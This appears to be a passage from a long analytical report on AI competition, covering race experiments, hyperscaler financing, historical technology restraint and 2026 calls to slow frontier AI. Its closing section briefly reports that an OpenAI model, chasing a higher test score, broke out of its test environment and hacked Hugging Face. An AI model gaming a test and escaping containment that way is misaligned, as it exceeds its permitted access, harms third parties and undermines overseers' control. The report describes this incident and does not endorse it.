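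Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the OpenAI models. Unsafe play didn't rise steadily with the number of rivals. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe play was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. The payoffs also changed with group size, so this isn't a clean test of whether more competitors mean more danger.

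It's unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven main models may have done better, but the researchers didn't give them that test.

Wording also mattered. Telling a model that its company's boss loved risk, rather than hated it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. A laboratory that used a language model to simulate its rivals could get almost any answer it wanted by changing how it described them.

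### What a £2 prize can show about executives and states

An Unsafe choice earned a participant only about three pence extra, before counting the prize, and stakes this small could bias the results in either direction. Participants may have gambled for fun or stopped paying attention, which would make them look more reckless than an executive would be. But an executive who expects to win trillions of dollars has much stronger reasons to race than they did.

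A bigger problem is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, much as a faulty product might ruin the company that released it. The models above are about disasters that hurt everyone, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to protect others, or whether they would trust a rival to do the same.

The participants were also ordinary people whom the researchers had put into a race, whereas the heads of frontier labs chose to enter one. Several founded companies to do so. These leaders are probably more competitive than the average participant and more confident that they can manage the danger. But they also have months to decide, and safety staff and boards to argue with them.

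Governments are even less like a single player in a game between two strangers. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president must also think about the next election, so a policy that is good for the country over 20 years may be bad for the party in power.

Many people in the experiment took risks whatever their general attitude to gambling, and they seemed to do so more after a rival had, even with only pennies at stake. This makes it more believable that careful executives could do the same, and it counts against the idea that only reckless people race.

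If people copy their rivals, they should copy restraint as well as recklessness. The participants had little chance to establish mutual restraint, because they couldn't talk, make promises or get to know each other. Executives and governments can do all three, but they can't see each other's moves as clearly. After each round, every participant saw exactly what the rival had done, while a lab may not learn for months that another has trained a stronger model.

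## Whether investors, lenders or shortages could halt the spending

Companies can race to develop AI only while they have enough money, chips and electricity. If any of these ran short, development could slow without any executive or government choosing a slower pace.

### From spare cash to other people's money

Meta's operations brought in about $32.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects. Its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was −$2.1 billion, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier, according to Gerut. Amazon's free cash flow fell to −$7.6 billion for the twelve months to June, from $18.2 billion the year before, CFO Dive reports.

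J.P. Morgan Asset Management once said the AI boom differed from earlier infrastructure booms because companies were mostly paying for it out of cash flow. But Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports a later Goldman Sachs estimate that capital spending would take about 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2026, a higher share than in the dot-com boom. The companies have since raised their budgets again.

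In August 2026, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* forecast that combined capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would pass $1.3 trillion by 2027. It also forecast that all six companies would have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and would not recover until 2029.

The recovery depends on revenue growing faster in 2028 while capital spending grows more slowly, which the agency generally assumes will happen. If the companies are still trying to outspend each other in 2028, the recovery will come later, and investors will have to cover the gap for longer.

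### How to spend more than you earn

The simplest way to borrow is to sell bonds. American hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*.

Another way is to rent a data centre that someone else builds. Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, found that by the end of 2025 five hyperscalers had promised $969 billion in future rent. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that hadn't started, up from $231 billion a year earlier.

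Some of these promises barely appear in the accounts. At the Hyperion campus, which Blue Owl's funds mostly own, Meta has committed about $12.3 billion for the first four years of rent, starting in 2029, and can renew for up to 20 years. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, which starts at $28 billion and falls over time, it may have to pay the difference. For example, if the agreed amount were $25 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta could owe $10 billion.

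Under American accounting rules, Meta has to record the later rent only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew the lease, and the guarantee only if a payment is probable. Meta can be too unsure about renewing to record the rent and still think a payment is unlikely, so it records neither. But it will eventually have to renew or leave, and either could be expensive.

Suppliers can also give their customers money to buy from them, which is known as a circular deal. In a November 2025 agreement, for example, Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion and Microsoft promised it up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on compute from Microsoft. Because that compute runs on Nvidia's chips, some of the $30 billion ends up with Nvidia.

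If half of the $30 billion paid for Nvidia chips, Nvidia would receive $15 billion in sales after investing $10 billion for a stake in Anthropic. Its sales would look healthy even though much of the money had come from Nvidia itself.

But the two suppliers put in at most $15 billion, so Anthropic had to find at least another $15 billion elsewhere. It has since earned more than that in a single quarter. A circular deal is much more dangerous when the customer's sales stall, because the supplier can lose its buyer and its investment at the same time.

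### Are customers paying enough?

Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, which left about $7 billion for salaries and everything else.

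Its share sale in November, the largest on record, raised about $81 billion more. That would pay for two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, but its compute bill has been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the money would last less than a year without revenue from customers.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, writes that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which 虎嗅网 says is 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year. It also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

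OpenAI may have enough money to last nearly three years at the 2026 rate. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, though the three-year estimate assumes that all of it is cash or easy to sell. Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting problem, since revenue had grown by almost 50% in the third quarter.

The slowdown is even weaker evidence about demand for AI as a whole. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, while Google's newest model was gaining users. Investors were hesitating over OpenAI just after they had bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares, which were trading 45% above their offer price in early December. They seemed to be choosing between labs rather than abandoning frontier AI.

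Trouble at one lab can still spread to other companies. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12% on the day of the reports about OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia's fell 8%, though probably partly because of Jensen Huang's Senate hearing the day before.

### Lenders will reach Oracle first

According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), investment booms usually end when companies no longer expect new projects to earn more than they cost to finance. A period of lower investment follows. Lenders can therefore end a boom just by charging more. S&P Global thinks the main risk is that companies will switch from cash to debt before they know whether the spending has paid off.

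Oracle is closest to that point. On 9 July, Standard and Poor's cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment grade, because of its rising capital spending, negative cash flow and dependence on a few customers, according to FactSet (2026). The agency expects Oracle to fall nearly $42 billion short in its 2027 financial year, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion, according to PPC Land.

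If lenders refused to provide any of that $42 billion, Oracle would have to cut its plans drastically. But the sum is only about 4% of what TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend in 2026. FactSet thinks the other hyperscalers could borrow much more before facing a downgrade, and some of them would want Oracle's customers. Lenders would slow the whole industry only if they lost confidence in the strongest borrowers too.

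### Can shareholders restrain Mark Zuckerberg?

Meta's shares slid in October 2025 after it warned that its costs would grow much faster in 2026, as Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reports. They fell again after its April 2026 results. In October 2026 they rose by more than 5% in the hours after its results, Gerut reports, but fell sharply the next day. Meta still plans to spend about twice as much on capital projects in 2026 as in 2025.

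A low share price mainly hurts companies that need to sell shares. If the price falls by a fifth, the company has to sell 25% more shares to raise the same amount. When those shares carry votes, a founder who keeps issuing them gradually loses control. This could have limited Zuckerberg's spending, because in May 2026 Meta's board saw forecasts that the company would raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

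Zuckerberg told a committee of independent directors that he wouldn't support a large share sale that reduced his voting power, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. The negotiations took eight months and 33 committee meetings. Gerut (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that the directors discussed resigning at one point.

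Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) shows that Zuckerberg's holding companies, which have 56.1% of the votes, approved a new class of non-voting shares in writing on 20 October, without a shareholder meeting. Meta can sell the shares from 2027. A Meta committee wanted the company to be ready to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options", so Meta was competing with Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI for investors as well as customers.

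The directors did win limits on Zuckerberg's share sales. He can sell only a fifth of his new shares freely, and has to give up a voting share for each of the rest that he sells. These limits don't restrict how much Meta can spend.

Six days later, Meta launched share offerings worth about $35 billion and outlined plans for up to $60 billion more in non-voting shares (EconoTimes, *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More*, 2026). Some shareholders sued to block the non-voting shares (Dina, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, 2026).

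Falls in Meta's share price haven't made Zuckerberg spend less, and the new shares make such falls easier for him to ignore. Investors can still refuse to buy, but Meta wrote in October that it had enough money for its current needs. A court may cost Meta more than its shareholders do. A New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over a privacy scandal, nearly a fifth of its 2026 capital budget, though Meta plans to appeal.

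### Chips, electricity and neighbours

Even companies with enough money can't immediately get chips that haven't been made. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and thought the most likely cause was demand for compute from Anthropic and OpenAI. Memory is scarce too, and rising component prices are one reason Oracle needs to borrow more.

While chips are this scarce, chip makers' output affects the pace of AI more than any one company's budget does, because rivals would buy most of the chips that one company gave up. A small loss of enthusiasm among investors might therefore not change how much compute the world adds.

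Investors told S&P Global Ratings that power, access to the grid and construction time could also become bottlenecks (Alvarez, 2026, *Investor sentiment toward hyperscalers and data center infrastructure remains constructive but cautious*). Insurance is getting harder to find too. A campus can be worth $20–50 billion while it is still under construction, far more than insurers usually cover in one place (Captive International, 2026, *Hyperscale data centres push beyond traditional insurance limits*).

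Local residents can block a site, but developers can often build elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data centre called Project Blue into the city. The developer changed the cooling system to use less water and pursued the project outside the city limits. Opposition would do more to slow AI if it spread to whole states, or to the regulators who approve power plants, because companies would have fewer places to build.

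### A ceiling on the labs' share

The leading labs also can't increase their share of the world's compute indefinitely, even if the industry keeps building. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI expects that within a few years OpenAI and Anthropic will no longer be able to increase their share.

Hitting this ceiling wouldn't be a disaster for them. Compute grows tenfold in about 20 months if it quadruples every year and in about 25 months if it triples, so the ceiling alone would add only about five months to each tenfold increase.

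The total is much less likely to keep tripling. In 2025 that took a 70% rise in hyperscalers' capital spending. If AI spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and kept growing by 70% a year, it would be nearly $5 trillion in 2030 alone. Analysts expect far less than that, with S&P Global reporting a forecast of $5.3 trillion in total by 2030 for the five biggest American hyperscalers.

Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when spending levels off, because chips keep improving and labs can still do research with the compute they have. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that the world's compute has just tripled in a year, each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, and no chips wear out:

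| Spending over the next three years | Growth in the world's compute |
|---|---|
| Rises enough to keep compute tripling each year | 27-fold |
| Stays flat | 4.5-fold |
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 2.7-fold |

### Would a crash slow AI or just change the owners?

One argument is that a crash would only change who owns the chips and buildings, because they would survive a bankruptcy. British railway shares crashed after 1845, but the network still grew from about 2,400 miles that year to more than 6,000 in 1850. Global Crossing, which had spent billions of dollars on fibre-optic cables, went bankrupt in 2002. A Singaporean company later bought most of it for $250 million, and the cables kept carrying data.

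AI equipment already goes to whoever can use it best. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips. After a crash, labs with paying customers could rent data centres at much lower prices.

One argument that a crash would slow AI is that earlier crashes cut new construction. British companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament had authorised at the height of the boom. American telecoms companies roughly halved their capital spending within three years of the 2000 peak. AI depends more on new equipment than either industry did, because rails and cables last for decades, while Moody's gives the main technology in a data centre a useful life of four to six years.

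The calculation above suggests that a crash would slow AI even if plenty of equipment passed to new owners. If spending halved and a surviving lab doubled its share of the world's compute, the lab would have about 5.5 times as much compute after three years as it started with, compared with 64 times at the fourfold yearly growth of recent years. Memory makers would have to lower their prices, which would narrow the gap but probably not by nearly enough to close it.

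Most of the slowdown would come after the first year. Until then, companies would still be installing chips they had already ordered, and the strongest labs might even get more compute than they had planned. By the time the slowdown came, fewer companies might control frontier AI, because those with the most cash, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, could buy what the others had to sell.

### What to look for in 2027

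The big cloud companies should update their spending plans in late January. If they spend less than planned because suppliers deliver late, while the price of renting chips keeps rising, shortages are setting the pace. If budgets and rental prices fall together, demand or funding is probably the problem, and other evidence could show how much it matters:

| What to look at | If AI is slowing down | If the equipment is only changing hands |
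|---|---|---|
| Compute used by the leading labs | Barely grows, even at lower prices | Keeps growing fast as rivals give up capacity |
| Data centres that a company abandons | Stay empty or unfinished | Find a new tenant within months |
| Orders for new chips and memory | Fall for more than a quarter or two | Recover as stronger companies replace weaker ones |

Meta's first sale of non-voting shares will test whether investors can restrain a founder. If they demand a steep discount, Zuckerberg could cut his budget, which would show that they can, or he could accept the discount and spend the money anyway, in which case they would only have made his plans more expensive.

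The best models' test scores will be less useful at first for detecting that the money is running out. Labs will train many of the models they release in 2027 on chips that companies ordered in 2025 and 2026, so those models could keep improving quickly for months after funding began to run short.

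## Whether valuable technologies have been held back before

A shortage of money or chips can slow AI without anyone choosing to slow it, but deliberate restraint requires people to turn down something they expect to be valuable. Both sides of the debate look to history to see whether people have ever done this. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, thinks past cases prove that "inevitable" is "a choice, not a physical law". Sceptics usually cite the atomic bomb as a counterexample.

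Selected examples can support either answer, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one. People held a technology back in the first four cases below, and in the last three they tried and failed or never tried.

| Case | How valuable it seemed | Who could do it | How visible it was | Who stopped it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Very, to researchers | Dozens of laboratories | Fairly, since most relied on public grants | Scientists, for about seven months |
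| Cloned or gene-edited babies | Prestigious, but few customers | Many laboratories and clinics | Easy to hide for a while | Laws and medical norms, for decades, with one famous breach |
| US supersonic airliner, 1971 | Good for prestige and exports, doubtful profits | Boeing, with federal money | Completely public | Congress, for more than 50 years |
| Nuclear tests and new nuclear states | Decisive in war | A few countries, later dozens | Explosions obvious, laboratories less so | Treaties, partly, since 1963 |
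| The atomic bomb, 1946 | Decisive in war | One country, soon two | Secret | Nobody |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 | Uncertain | Any country with good biologists | Very easy to hide | Nobody, for about 20 years |
| Long-range missiles, 1957–61 | Decisive in war | Two countries | Hidden until spy satellites | Nobody |

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1971, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Janet Mertz, the student working on the experiment, gave it up.

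Other laboratories soon began combining genes from different species too. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as work that could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and work with DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all complied.

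The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. They required airlocks and showers for the most dangerous work, and some experiments had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of this research in the United States, so it could cut off funding to anyone who ignored the rules.

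Commercial interests were already putting pressure on this arrangement. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). One of the technique's inventors helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and a university laboratory broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene.

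In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg didn't think that pausing experiments until scientists agreed on safety rules, as they had with recombinant DNA, would work for later disputes. He cited economic self-interest and deeper ethical and religious disagreements. The researchers asked to pause in 1974 were academics who mostly shared one funder and expected to start again soon, whereas AI labs have different funders and customers waiting.

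### One breach and three children

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Thirty years later, there is no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit, has been almost as rare.

No world treaty forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a survey of 96 countries, found that 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Some of these bans come from a European convention, which binds 29 countries according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). The United States has no explicit ban, but the NIH can't fund such research and the drug regulator can't consider trials, according to Scientific American.

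In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. He had needed only a small team, and the authorities apparently found out too late to stop him. He spent three years in prison and is now doing gene-editing research again, without government support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). China tightened its rules, and scientists around the world, including some pioneers of the editing method he had used, condemned him.

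The rules didn't stop one determined person, but nobody is known to have followed him. One reason is that there was little money in it, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, which is cheaper and safer.

This may be changing. In June 2026, Knoepfler called for a temporary moratorium because the science was moving so quickly (*New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, 2026). Three scientific and industry groups had already asked for a ten-year moratorium (Foong, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2025). A New York startup called Origin Genomics is trying to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). If such companies find paying customers, the next few years will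 be a much better test of the norm than the last thirty years were.

### An airliner that lost its sponsor

The American supersonic airliner is the only one of the four cases in which a country stopped while its rivals carried on. President Kennedy launched the programme in 1963, and Boeing later won the contract to build it. By 1971, the British and French Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 were both flying. Supporters warned that the United States would lose a vital industry to foreigners. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In March 1971, both houses of Congress voted to end the programme's funding.

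Boeing could have continued the project with its own money, but the government had been covering most of the development costs and no private investor wanted to take over. A narrow vote in one legislature was therefore enough to end it.

The United States lost little by giving up the race. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and they never earned back their development costs. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. The case shows that some races aren't worth winning, but it is a limited precedent for AI, because Congress gave up a plane that probably would have lost money. Congress also doesn't pay for Google's data centres, so it would have to ban or tax them, which is harder than refusing to fund a plane.

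### Limits on the bomb

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped nuclear tests in late 1958, without a treaty. The pause lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Within two months it had set off the largest bomb ever tested.

The treaty of 1963 lasted much longer. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. It didn't ban underground tests, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections for them. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons. The great powers stopped underground tests only in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

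Efforts to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons have worked better. In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, while five kept theirs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one explanation for why this was possible, which is that the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

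The superpowers limited their own nuclear weapons much less strictly than those of other countries. Their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads. The nuclear case is therefore a good precedent for leading countries preventing others from catching up, but a poor one for leading countries holding themselves back.

Carl Shulman, who helped develop the 2013 model of a race to build AI, compared an AI pause to nuclear disarmament in a comment on Sharpe's essay. He supports agreements to cut nuclear arsenals, but he wouldn't want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. For similar reasons, he opposes an American pause on AI without an agreement. He accepts that China might slow down too, because it copies American models, but he still expects the gap to close.

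### When restraint failed

In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international body should control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspectors first, and it refused. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years later.

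Hatz lists several reasons for the failure, including secrecy, domestic politics and growing hostility between the two countries. She also cites the argument that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could easily make the same objection to a proposal to freeze AI at today's level, since American labs are ahead.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed in a different way, because the Soviet Union signed it and then cheated. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and banned countries from developing or keeping these weapons, but it provided no inspectors. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials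 blamed the deaths on bad meat. Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969. It could tolerate the risk of other countries cheating because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that paused AI might not have a comparable safeguard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that two countries can keep to a mutual pause on AI only as long as each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

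In the missile gap, the United States raced to overcome a Soviet lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. Soviet leaders encouraged this belief by boasting, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to lower its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, fewer than the United States already had.

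Kennedy's government still deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built a huge force of its own, so the race became real. Better information corrected the mistake about Soviet missiles but came too late to stop the spending. Something similar could happen with AI if a government funds a crash programme to match a Chinese programme that doesn't exist, such as the "AGI Manhattan Project" Sam Altman warned about.

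### How AI Impacts looked for cases

AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace helped to found, has looked for examples more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others, or for other ethical reasons. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then picked promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises:

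| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents and political decisions |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during Covid | Ethics boards |

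In each case, the people who refused permission had little to gain from granting it. An ethics board, for example, gets the blame if a volunteer dies but hardly any credit if a vaccine arrives a month early.

Delaying a technology could also lead to further delays. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how nuclear plants got cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and protests began to slow construction around 1970. With fewer plants being built, engineers learned less about building them cheaply, and high costs became another reason not to build.

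Some restraint is fragile, though. For about 30 years, climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

These numbers are much larger than anything at stake with Concorde, but AI Impacts has a serious doubt about them. Society might have gained trillions from faster vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more. If they wouldn't have, this isn't an example of companies turning down a trillion dollars. Frontier AI is different because customers already pay the labs billions.

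### Would someone else have found it?

People who think technology is inevitable often point out that inventors keep having the same idea at the same time. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

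Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that show how common such coincidences are, which a list like this can't. In surveys and databases of scientific work, two teams make the same discovery independently about 2–3% of the time, and disputes over American patents suggest a far lower rate for inventions. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is 54–67%. Most ideas may therefore depend on individuals more than Ogburn and Thomas thought.

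But Clancy also finds that people duplicate each other's work more often when everyone knows a discovery will be important. Advances in AI are widely expected to be important, so if one lab gave up on a promising training method, another would probably find it before long.

However, inventing a technology does not by itself bring it into wide use. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of the light bulb before Edison. Yet electricity did not reach half of American homes until the 1920s, because someone had to pay for power stations and cables.

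The atomic bomb is an even better example, because the date of the first one depended on whether a government was willing to pay for it. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in at least five countries soon realised that it might make a bomb possible. Only the United States had built one by 1945, after spending about $2 billion and employing some 130,000 people at the peak. The Soviet Union needed four more years, even with the help of spies, and Britain needed seven.

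Frontier AI today is more like the project to build the atomic bomb than the discovery of fission. Simultaneous invention is therefore a strong reason to expect that someone will find the key ideas, but it is little help in predicting who will spend $200 billion a year using them, or when.

### What people forget

Restraint looks rarer than it was because the weapons that governments considered and never built are much less well known than weapons like the atomic bomb. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need much more investigation.

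Abandoned technologies also tend to look less valuable in hindsight. Concorde's losses make it seem obvious that Congress was right to stop funding an American supersonic airliner, but nobody knows what a third or fourth generation of these aircraft would have cost to run. Early versions of many successful technologies lost money too. A sceptic can always say that people gave up a technology only because it wasn't worth having, and the later versions that might prove otherwise were never built.

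Lists of restraint have the opposite bias. Researchers who look for technologies that people held back will find them, and some will be projects that didn't work. We can't use Maas's list or the AI Impacts cases to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because they leave out the times when people wanted to stop something and failed. A fairer test would start with all the technologies that experts in, say, 1960 expected to be valuable, and count how many were built, dropped as useless or deliberately held back.

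Until someone does that, we can use history to show that people have sometimes turned down valuable technologies, but not to estimate how likely they are to turn down the next one.

### Where AI fits

AI resembles the technologies that were held back in several ways. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and only a few companies can do it. Training is also fairly easy to detect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and that a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. Governments could monitor the chips, data centres and factories much as inspectors monitor uranium. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

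An observer can see a data centre without knowing what happens inside it. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine. The Soviet Union similarly hid its biological weapons behind laboratories that seemed to be doing ordinary medical research.

The ease of copying AI models is a bigger difference. A country that wants a second nuclear bomb has to produce more enriched uranium or plutonium, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. Barnett puts the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and a few chips can be enough to run one. Even if a government deleted a dangerous model, it couldn't easily prove that no copies were left. He Jiankui's breach led to the birth of three gene-edited children, while a similar breach in AI could produce a model that thousands of people could use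 within days.

The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability also keeps falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the fastest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 30 in two years. Uranium enrichment has become easier too, but much more slowly. Barnett therefore thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to cover some research as well as chips, and research is much harder to inspect.

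AI seems to differ most from the four restrained cases in how profitable it is. Scientists paused recombinant DNA work before there was an industry, and hardly anyone was buying edited embryos. Frontier AI already has more than a billion users. Chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-damaging chemicals used in fridges and spray cans, may be a closer match. AI Impacts lists them as a possible case but hasn't studied them. Companies were selling them worldwide when governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, but the same companies could make and sell substitutes instead. Restraint would be far easier for AI if safer kinds could earn nearly as much as the most capable models, but so far the labs don't seem to believe they could.

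Restraint is even harder when a technology has military uses. The great powers limited nuclear tests and restricted other countries' access to nuclear weapons, but went on improving their own for decades. They cut back only when each was fairly sure that the other couldn't gain much by cheating. American and Chinese leaders don't yet have that confidence about AI, and a pause would have to be very short for either to risk it alone. Even a pause of seven months, as long as the one biologists observed in 1974 and 1975, would use up most or all of the American lead over China.

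## Whether the rivals can agree to slow down

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major lab did. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same month. When an interviewer asked Sundar Pichai why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to pause, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" Fortune (2023) reported that he thought a pause would work only if governments were involved.

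In 2026, the calls to slow down came from the labs themselves, including people with the power to pause something.

### From July's statement to nine hours in September

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its 1,171 signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control. It calls on Washington to back international work on ways of controlling how fast automated AI development goes.

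The signatories wanted to make sure that slowing down would be possible later, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* explains, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A lab that planned to continue at full speed could therefore support the statement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

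John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. This matters in a trust dilemma, where a lab that would like to hold back will do so only if it believes its rivals would too.

The signatories also had in mind an accident from days earlier, when an OpenAI model trying to get a higher score on a test broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

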